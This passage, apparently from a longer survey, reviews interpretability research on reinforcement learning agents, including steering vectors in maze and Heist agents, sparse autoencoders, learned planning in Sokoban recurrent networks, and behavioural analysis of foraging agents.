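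Turner, who supervised the project, made a second vector by opening a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this *top-right vector* drew the mouse more strongly to the corner. It often worked in other mazes, although vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to strange places in larger ones. At ten times the vector's normal strength, the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly, but at twenty times its moves made no sense. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

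The two vectors also worked together. When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. The cheese vector also worked on nearly all the other networks from the same study. The clear exception was the network trained with cheese only in the corner square. That network never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

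More recent methods use more than a pair of images. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) tries to make a trained policy prefer one of two routes to the same goal in a grid. It builds steering vectors by comparing activations from complete, successful journeys along each route, and also tests a new method that finds the vector with a single gradient update. The most useful edit can�depend on the robots' positions and surroundings, so *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning to choose a new edit at each step. The original network stays unchanged.

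### A motive or a belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of the network's representation of a goal. One reader objected that the channels might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief but not the agent's desire for cheese, and the channels change when the cheese moves. The team's first account of the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes the channels similarly, as inputs that pass information about the cheese's location to other, goal-oriented circuits.

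A member of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the mouse towards the cheese, so changing where the agent locates the cheese is one way of changing its motivation. The team member added that any motive must consist of simple operations that don't look like motives on their own. The critic accepted this point but argued that the distinction matters for control. Someone who wants a more capable agent to pursue something else can't rely on giving it false beliefs, because it may use those beliefs in complicated plans with unpredictable results. The team member agreed.

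The experiments fit the critic's description better. If the channels encoded how much the mouse wants cheese, strengthening them should make it take longer detours to get some. Adding the cheese vector, which strengthens the response to cheese across the whole layer, had no such effect. The later layers, which turn positions into moves, presumably make the mouse approach the place that the channels mark. The top-right vector looks more like a motive, and the researchers suggest that it raises the priority of reaching the corner. But it too comes from a visible difference between two mazes, so it may instead make the network respond as if a path to the corner were open.

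### Three keys and a gem

The maze contains only one kind of object, so researchers can't use it to study how a network distinguishes between several. In 2026, a master's student at the University of Cape Town studied this in Heist, a related game in which an agent collects up to three keys to open matching locks and reach a gem. The locks force the agent to take the blue key first, then the green, then the red. The student used PPO to train a network for about 800 million steps. The network had five convolutional layers, like the one Hilton and colleagues used for CoinRun, and learned to complete the game almost every time.

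The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks, placed one object in each arm and varied their positions. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time. In training, "blue first" and "take whatever opens the next lock" led to the same choices whenever all three keys were present. Without locks, only "blue first" favors the blue key, so the result suggests that the agent mostly follows the fixed order.

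To see how the network distinguishes the objects, the student recorded the same walk through a T-shaped maze four times, once each with the blue key, the green key, the red key and the gem at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average strengths. As the agent walked, the activations for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the last two convolutional layers.

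If the strength of the activations determines the target, shifting them all by the same amount might change the target. The student tested this by adding a single number, an offset, to every activation in a layer. In the cross-shaped maze, the agent then made the following choices.

| Layer edited | Offset | Object | How often the agent took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
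| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.3 | Red key | 75% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.4 | Gem | 12% |

In the first convolutional layer, the best offset sent the agent to the gem 50% of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze, and the offsets controlled its choice much better than steering vectors like those used on the mouse. But the student had to try many values to find the right offset. A negative offset led to the red key in one layer and a positive offset did so in another, so no general rule predicted the result.

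### Regions that the agent still has to visit

Following the activations through whole games suggested an explanation. Activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still had something to do, and they jumped towards zero around each object the agent collected. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 at the end. A positive offset therefore makes the start of a game resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This explains the switch to green, but the student could not explain why a negative offset leads to the red key.

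The student tested the explanation by setting the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, as if the agent had already finished there. The maze was unchanged and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm every time. It avoided the edited arms no matter which objects they contained, so the signal marks places rather than particular objects. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

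This is the best evidence in the study, because these activations are regularly zero in normal play. In another experiment, the student redirected the agent by changing a channel at one position, but this mostly required values above the 99.9th percentile of those seen in normal play. The offsets also push the network into states it would not normally reach. The student acknowledges that such edits may work through a different mechanism from the one the agent normally uses to choose its target.

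Most of the results also come from a single *checkpoint*, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The pattern of negative regions appeared in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed over time. A channel that can be used to steer the agent at one checkpoint might therefore not work after further training.

Linear probes gave some idea of where the network chooses a target. From the second convolutional layer onwards, they could identify the current target with more than 96% accuracy, which rose to 99.3% before falling in the later, fully connected layers. Accuracy for the direction of the next move peaked in a later layer, at 67.3%. The student concludes that the network first identifies its target and then works out how to get there. The division isn't sharp, however, since probes could already predict the direction with 63.6% accuracy in the layer where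 they identified the target best.

The student suggests that networks may use separate channels when there is one goal and shared channels when there are several. The comparison with the mouse can't confirm this, because the mouse's network had three times as many convolutional layers and a different task. Cheese was also the only object in the mouse's mazes, so the 11 channels might have responded to keys and gems as well if there had been any.

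### Looking for cleaner features with sparse autoencoders

Another possible reason the Heist channels respond to every object is that each channel blends separate signals for the blue, green and red keys. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes parts of several quantities, and each quantity is spread over several activations.

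For example, suppose a layer with two units has to represent three keys. It could assign them three directions, such as (1, 0) for blue, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for red. The first unit responds to all three keys, and neither unit represents just one key. But if only one key matters at a time, the values of the two units together still identify it.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network trained on recordings of another network's activations. An encoder converts each set of activations h into a longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and a decoder uses these features to produce a reconstruction ĥ of the original activations. Training minimises

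‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each situation with as few of them as possible. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. In the example with three keys, the ideal solution has one feature for each direction, so a green key activates only the green feature. Researchers can then find out what a feature responds to and test whether changing the feature changes the agent's behaviour.

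The student trained sparse autoencoders on the last two convolutional layers of the Heist agent, with four times as many features as channels. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, and the agent played about as well with the reconstructions as with the originals. But the features were no easier to interpret than the channels. A single feature could still redirect the agent towards several different objects, depending on how strongly the student activated it. Training five autoencoders for each layer gave similar results.

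The student concludes that the network uses shared channels, and that the pattern isn't a side effect of squeezing too many signals into too few channels. The autoencoder results are reasonable evidence for this but not proof, since the autoencoders processed each position in the grid separately. If the network identifies its target from a pattern spread across the maze, they could miss it.

Sparse autoencoders have produced more readable features in another game agent. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets without knowing which of two rules applies. The two rules assign each shape to different buckets, so a single attempt reveals which one applies. The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and its input includes its recent moves and whether the game accepted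 them. It often starts by guessing one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects its move.

Some individual features matched parts of this strategy. One was active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that succeeded about half the time. Another was active when it correctly put squares in bucket 2. To test the features more generally, Tan and colleagues selected those that indicated a particular shape or bucket with at least 80% accuracy. At least one of the selected features was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape, and in every decision involving a given bucket.

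The result for buckets is less impressive than it looks. When any of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because each feature added its own false alarms. The bucket is also part of the agent's move, and Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's moves as well as reconstruct its activations. That training makes the autoencoder more likely to find features that match moves, even if the agent's network doesn't separate them so neatly. They also didn't test whether altering features would make the agent choose a different bucket. The Heist study did alter features to test their effect on its agent, though those features were less readable.

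## The Sokoban agent that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box in a corner therefore stays there for good, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. Every box needs a target, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, although dozens of moves may pass before the player gets stuck.

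The reward can make such pushes attractive. An agent earns 1 for each box it gets onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off one, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses a little for every step. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the first target earns 1 immediately, but it seals the corridor, so the agent can no longer finish the level and earn the 10. To avoid such traps, an agent has to look ahead or have learned very good rules of thumb.

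### A network that computes several times before each move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a model-free agent that plays Sokoban very well. Its network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a network with a memory that it updates at every step. In this agent's ConvLSTMs, the memory is a stack of 32 grids, called channels, each with one position for every square of the board. Small filters, or kernels, update each position using the values there and at neighbouring positions. The main version of the DRC has three ConvLSTM layers and runs them all three times before every move. Each run is called a *tick*, and the three ticks add up to nine layers of computation per move. The memory carries over to the next move.

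The researchers trained the network with IMPALA on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes. Nothing in the network's design makes it compare sequences of moves.

Many definitions of planning require an agent to look ahead with an explicit model, which would exclude the DRC. Guez and colleagues question these definitions by asking how to classify a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They judged the DRC by its behaviour, testing it for three abilities they would expect of a planner.

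A planner should be able to solve new layouts. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A large ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory, solved 96%, and a network with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84%. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%.

It should also learn from limited data. A DRC trained on only 10,000 levels had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points.

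Finally, a planner should perform better with extra computation. Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which they had selected because a weaker agent had failed each one ten times. A simpler LSTM without the grid layout did not improve with the extra steps.

An agent with elaborate heuristics might behave like this, though one with a few simple reflexes would not. For example, a network could use the extra time to pass information about risky squares across the board without planning a route.

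### A definition with three conditions

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a DRC to tell these possibilities apart. The paper describes an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses those evaluations to choose what to do. The agent doesn't need a separate world model, as long as it predicts the consequences somehow.

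The researchers trained their own DRC for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 boards, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. They looked for plans in its memory, watched how these plans developed, and altered them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

### Reading the plan from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan as a map, with separate information for every square. They thought the map might record the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either value can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill in the correct values only after it had finished playing.

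For each square, a linear probe predicted the answer from the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. In the second layer, the probes for box pushes had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 across the four directions. An F1 score combines the share of predicted pushes that are correct with the share of actual pushes that were predicted, and a perfect score is 1. A probe given only the contents of the square scored at most 0.31, and one also given the eight surrounding squares scored at most 0.42. Probes for the agent's own path were somewhat less accurate than those for box pushes, with scores of 0.82 to 0.83 in the same layer.

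The network could instead have stored its plan as a list, such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues tested this by training probes on an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters but did not do much better than probes given only the board, which is evidence against a simple list.

When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes had gaps or errors, more often in the agent's path than in the paths of the boxes.

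### How the plan develops before the first move

Over the first few ticks, the arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, often for several boxes at once. This is *bidirectional search*, which can be efficient because the search from each end has to cover only part of the distance.

Some routes changed as the network continued computing. In one level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, which was the only one the first box could reach. By the fifth tick, the arrows for the second box led elsewhere. In another level, the first route ran through a corridor where the agent could not have got behind the box to push it, and the network soon replaced this route with a longer one. The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often such corrections happen.

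For a broader test, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks per game. They compared the plan decoded at each tick with what the agent later did. The plan became steadily more accurate in all three layers.

They also built levels around the corridor trap. Without extra time, the agent tended to push the nearest box onto the target at the entrance and block the corridor. It needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors 2 squares long, two steps for corridors of 10 squares and three for corridors of 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the planned first move changed once the path reached the entrance.

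The delay is consistent with the network extending a route square by square. It could also come from a warning that spreads along the corridor, because small filters need time to carry any information across the board. The decoded path makes route extension the more likely explanation.

The network also made plans in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers removed the player from the board, the arrows still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels they later disappeared. The plan changed in all five published examples when a new wall blocked its route, but in only three out of five when the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

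### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether the network uses them. Each probe has a vector for every possible answer, and adding an answer's vector to the activations at a square should make the network represent that answer there. This is the same operation as adding a steering vector to the maze network, but applied to chosen squares.

The researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 25 with a short and a long path for a box. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short path. They added the vector for "never" along that path and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

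| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better than random vectors in every layer, most clearly for the agent's path. Results with random vectors varied enormously, though, and some of these vectors succeeded often. Simply disturbing the network along the short path can apparently divert the agent, which may explain part of the probe vectors' success too.

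Another experiment is harder to explain in that way. The researchers built 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra thinking time. They edited the agent's memory so that it represented the agent stepping into the corridor or pushing the nearest box out of the way. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels it otherwise always failed. Random damage might cause a detour, but is unlikely to help the agent avoid a trap.

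### A plan without a search?

An agent can have a plan without having compared it with others. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish a *plan*, a sequence of future actions, from a *search*, which generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They studied another DRC, trained on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls), and were confident that it had plans but doubted that it searched.

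Their probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. On hard levels, editing the memory to represent a different push made the box move that way in 49.3% of cases. The edits tended to fail when the new push would have left the box stuck, for example against a wall it later had to move away from. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

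Edits to the agent's own path had much less effect, at 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures. Bush and colleagues instead found the agent's path easier to change than a box's. But they edited several squares repeatedly in levels with two clear routes, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square in ordinary hard levels.

Two negative results raised doubts about whether the network searches. The researchers could not find a value attached to each plan. They also found no correlation between how much thinking time helped and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. It might instead form one plan and keep correcting it.

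In the same study, the agent sometimes walks in a circle before making an irreversible move, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. The decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that the agent benefits from the extra computation. The researchers then trained an agent that could also stand still for a smaller penalty. It spent as many steps on such delays as the original agent but stood still for more of them. Someone who only watched the original agent could easily have mistaken the circling for a flaw.

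### The channels that hold the route

Probes show what a network represents but not how it computes those representations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network's weights to find out how it constructs a plan. They first inspected all 96 channels in its memory by hand and found they could read many of them without a probe.

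| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future box pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 *path channels*. If a "box down" channel is active at a square, the agent will later push a box down from that square. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over, and then appears in a short-term one.

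To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their activations from a single observation. When they did this to the 59 path channels, the share of medium-difficulty levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. For the other 37 channels, it fell by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

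They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, and tested this on 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that feed the output | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels one stage earlier | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box path, using the earlier probes | 82.5% |
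| Agent path, using the earlier probes | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are weak evidence of planning, because the channels that got them come just before the output. The result for box path channels is more informative, since the network has to translate a change in them into a move by the agent. Agent path channels scored low because they influence the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

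### One small board, step by step

The simplified example below shows how the network builds a route. The room has walls on all sides, and letters mark the relevant squares.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor | floor | floor | floor |
| floor | a (box) | b | c |
| floor | d | e | f |
| floor | g | h | i (target) |

The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The example omits the zigzag routes through e because the network favours straight lines.

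First, kernels that read the board mark where routes could begin and end. The box at a activates "down" and "right" at a. The target at i activates "right" at h and "down" at f, because either push would move a box onto the target.

*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these fragments. A box pushed down from a arrives at d, so the forward kernel for "down" copies the activation from a to d. The backward kernel for "down" copies the activation from f to c, the square above it. The kernels for "right" do the same sideways, from a to b and from h to g. On a larger board, the fragments would keep growing by about one square per layer. Separate, weaker kernels pass activation from one direction to another, which creates turns.

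| Stage | "Down" is active at | "Right" is active at |
|---|---|---|
| Ends marked | a, f | a, h |
| Fragments extended | a, d, c, f | a, b, g, h |
| One route selected | a, d | g, h |

After the extension there are two complete routes, but the agent can push the box in only one direction from square a. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other, while each channel reinforces itself. Suppose "down" starts at 1.1 and "right" at 1.0, and that in each round a channel's new value is 1.5 times its own value minus half the other's. After one round the values are 1.15 and 0.95, and after two, 1.25 and 0.85. The gap doubles each round, so "right" is below zero by the fifth. The rest of its route then loses its connection to the box and fades.

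These numbers are invented, but Taufeeque and colleagues observed the same process in the real network on a board with two equally good routes. Both routes were visible in the first step, and within four ticks the network had settled on "down" at the box's square. Its weights reinforce "down" slightly more than "right", which broke the tie. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active on such a board.

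Suppose there are walls at e and g, so that d is a dead end. A further push down from d would hit a wall, and the "down" channel receives a negative value there. The backward kernel copies this value to a, just as it would a positive one. This weakens "down" at a, so "right" wins. The kernels that build routes also remove them, which lets the network backtrack.

The researchers tested this by making the negative values at a wall positive. On one large board, the plan then ran through the wall. Across 512 levels, they looked for places where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for short-term channels, because their negative values also arise from competition between directions.

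### Boards larger than those in training

This mechanism also explains why the network fails on some large boards. A route's activations weaken as the kernels extend it, and the kernels never had to extend a route very far on the training boards. The network solved one winding level at 20 by 20 squares but failed on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions because the route faded before its two ends met.

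Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the network's route-building by multiplying the weights that update its memory by a constant. The agent then solved the 40 by 40 version without further training. The main text of their paper gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan on a 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop. Larger constants evidently make the network less able to backtrack.

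The original output layers accept only boards of the size used in training, so for these tests the researchers replaced them with a small linear probe that reads the next action from the memory. The result therefore applies to the part of the network that forms plans and does not show that the complete agent could play on larger boards. It is still good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers identified why the network failed and fixed it with one targeted change.

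### Does the network evaluate its plans?

The experiments leave little doubt that the DRC forms plans and acts on them. It also predicts some of their consequences. The extension kernels encode where a push moves a box, and the negative values encode that walls block it. The network learned this part of a world model without being trained to predict the next board. Researchers found it in the weights, whereas Richens and colleagues use a theorem to infer such knowledge from an agent's choices.

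The network can choose a longer plan over a shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues set up its memory with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although each extra step reduces its reward. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

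The network therefore seems to choose the route that connects first or most strongly, without measuring the length of each. On an ordinary board no route has a head start, so the shortest usually connects first. In training, this rule earned almost the same reward as comparing lengths would have, just as heading for the lamp in the corridor earned the same reward as heading for the exit.

Bush and colleagues' definition allows for this. The network forms sequences of pushes, predicts where they lead, rejects those that hit an obstacle, and uses a heuristic to choose which of the routes that reach a target to follow. The evidence that it plans is weaker under a stricter definition, which requires an agent to calculate the value of each plan and select the one with the highest value.

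In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations resemble Q-values, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network uses them to choose a direction. They therefore describe the DRC as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They acknowledge that the resemblance is loose, since the activations don't reflect the penalty for each step, which would make a real Q-value lower for a longer route.

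### What remains unexplained

The description of the mechanism is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. The extension pattern appears when they average many kernels, but most of the individual kernels they show for downward pushes don't match it exactly. They also can't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the chosen route for no good reason.

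Most of the analysis concerns one trained network, but the researchers found similar path channels and extension kernels in four others trained from different random weights. Most of these four also had the same kind of competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though all five networks had the same architecture and played the same game.

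That architecture suits Sokoban unusually well. Each position in the network's memory corresponds to a square on the board, and each kernel links neighbouring squares, which matches the one-square distance that a push moves a box. Sokoban also suits bidirectional search because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points at both ends, which few environments have.

Bush and colleagues looked for planning in a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers, which has no memory and no repeated ticks. Their probes for box pushes became more accurate until about the tenth block, and their probes for the agent's path until about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network works out the boxes' routes before the agent's movements, using successive blocks in place of ticks. The researchers examined four levels closely, and in two of them the network had formed a successful plan by the tenth block. Editing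 the first block with probe vectors often made the agent take the longer route, though the vectors had to be four times their usual strength.

These results are preliminary, but they indicate that an agent can learn to plan without recurrence. This ResNet also keeps one position for every square of the board through all its blocks, so the results don't show that an agent could learn to plan without a grid.

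The evidence is weaker in Mini PacMan, a game where an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on this game and first looked for the kind of map they had found in Sokoban, which covers the agent's path for the rest of the episode, but found little sign of it. After trying other possibilities, they could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths were usually connected and often led to a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, but they changed more than those in Sokoban.

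The researchers adopted the 16-step version only after their first choice had failed, although a shorter planning horizon would make sense in a game with moving ghosts. They also report no experiments in which they edited the paths to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. The probes may therefore have picked up information about where the agent was likely to go, rather than a plan that it used. Bush and colleagues state that it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

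## Foraging and running agents studied through their behaviour

In Sokoban, researchers could guess what a plan would look like before searching for one, because the game consists of pushing boxes along routes. In a larger and less orderly world, they may not know which concepts to look for. Biologists face the same difficulty with animals. They often record long stretches of behaviour, with brain activity where possible, and look for regularities in both. Some researchers now study trained agents this way, with the advantage that they can record every action and activation.

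### When to leave a patch

Foraging suits this approach because biologists have worked out how an ideal forager would behave. A patch yields less food the longer an animal feeds there, but the animal finds no food while travelling to a new one. According to the *marginal value theorem*, the animal should leave when the patch's yield drops below the environment's average yield, travel time included. If the yield falls by 1% per step, for example, the best stay is about 86 steps when the next patch is 50 steps away and about 115 when it is 100 steps away.

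In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 model-free agents with memory in a simulated landscape with two patches. The agents stayed in a patch about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches, and many animals also stay longer when patches are farther apart. On average, the agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than the theoretical optimum. Discounting explains at least part of this, since it makes a distant patch worth less, and agents that discounted less came closer to the optimum. Each patch darkened as its yield fell, so an agent could have used a simple heuristic, such as leaving when the patch reached a certain darkness. But to match the observed behaviour, that threshold would have to change with the distance between patches.

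In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) compared two model-free agents with a model-based one on a similar task. They conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximisation alone, leads agents to leave patches efficiently. But they trained all three for only 1.5 million steps, compared with 120 million in the earlier study. Since model-free agents generally need more experience than model-based ones, the two model-free agents may have had too little training.

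### A larger world with hidden food

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied foraging in a much more complicated environment, ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the grid. Cows provide food in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. The agent must also drink, sleep and avoid predators. At each step it earns 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. After the agent dies, it starts again in a newly generated arena, so it has to learn how to explore rather than memorise a map.

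The researchers trained the agents with PPO for 3 billion steps. Each agent's network had 512 recurrent units, which carry information from one step to the next. The researchers also trained the network to estimate the agent's current position relative to its starting point, using the true coordinates as targets. The agent is still model-free because this extra task doesn't train it to predict the effects of its actions.

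Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near the start. After about 20,000 training updates, they abruptly began to travel further and make more tools. The reward curve reflected only part of this change. Fully trained agents began each new arena with a series of loops, leaving the starting point in a different direction each time, then switched to travelling between patches they had already found. Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) report in *ForageWorld* that the agents went directly to some patches they had not seen for hundreds of steps. The loops resemble published tracks of ants and bees, although the researchers compared them only by eye.

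They also used an algorithm to sort the agents' movements into three types by step length and turning angle. Short-range movement was common near food, and mid-range movement was common when predators were around. The algorithm had no information about food or predators, so these matches suggest that it found meaningful types of behaviour.

### How the agents choose a patch

To find out what draws agents back to a patch, Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions by five agents, treating the point 50 steps before the agent ate as the moment of decision. They used logistic regression, as in the study of the maze-solving mouse. Agents favoured patches that they had visited recently (a coefficient of 0.60) and where they had seen many cows (0.53). They slightly avoided patches where they had met predators (0.09) and slightly favoured those where their reports of their own position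 had been less accurate (0.09). The researchers interpret the latter as a possible attempt to reduce uncertainty. The paper describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the coefficient in its appendix indicates the opposite.

These are correlations, and together they explain little of the variation in the agents' choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.12). The regression also omits distance. A recently visited patch is often nearby, so an agent that went to the closest food would also seem to prefer patches it had recently visited. Adding distance to the regression would show how much of the preference remains.

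### Memory, position and planning

The researchers then fitted linear decoders, which work like linear probes but predict a quantity instead of a category. From the network's activations at one moment, the decoders could estimate the agent's past and future positions, up to 50 to 100 steps away, better than a baseline based on its average movement. The researchers take this as evidence of memory and planning.

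The evidence for planning is weak, because much about an agent's future position can be predicted from its present one. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena can only stay there or head back west, whether or not it has a plan. A stricter test would compare the decoders with predictions from the agent's true position and direction of travel, much as Bush and colleagues compared their Sokoban probes with probes given only the board.

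Simmons-Edler and colleagues did run some interventions, but all of them involved training new agents under different conditions.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No recurrent memory | Agents got stuck in small loops and died much sooner |
| No position-reporting task | Decoders fell to chance, and agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones |
| 90% of the network's connections removed | Performance was similar, and position was easier to decode |
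| View limited to the squares ahead | Agents began long-range exploration earlier in training |
| No ability to hurt predators | Agents moved and survived much as before |

The first result is good evidence that the agents need memory, and the last suggests that they survive by avoiding predators rather than fighting them. The second weakens the claim that an internal map emerged by itself, because the decodable positions depended on a training task that supplied the true coordinates. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes these coordinates as privileged information. The paper also reports that removing the task changed little about how the agents moved, although the team's conference abstract states that agents trained with it explored more. If the loops and return trips persist without the task, they don't depend on a position signal that a linear decoder can read.

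Retraining can show what a behaviour needs to develop. *Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents* (2025) retrains virtual fish with different senses, movements and energy penalties. Vision with two eyes, swimming in short bursts and a penalty for using energy were together enough to produce hunting like that of real zebrafish larvae. But retraining creates a different network, so it can't show what the original one computes. To find that out, researchers would have to edit the activations of a running agent, as they did to test plans in Sokoban.

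In a 2026 article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish implicit planning from step-by-step decisions or a simple heuristic. They still regard the decoding results as a strong sign of planning.

### Grouping an agent's internal states

The regression and the decoders require researchers to choose variables such as cows or position in advance. With clustering, researchers instead group similar moments first and then work out what they have in common. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) introduced this approach for deep Q-networks in *Graying the black box*. They recorded 120,000 game states and the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in each state. They then used the t-SNE algorithm to place the states on a flat map, with states that had similar activations close together, and examined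 the clusters and how play moved between them.

In Breakout, the agent entered a group of clusters where it dug a tunnel on the left side of the wall, and it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order. In the submarine game Seaquest, it never picked up more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. That bonus comes late, and training had reduced every reward to the same size.

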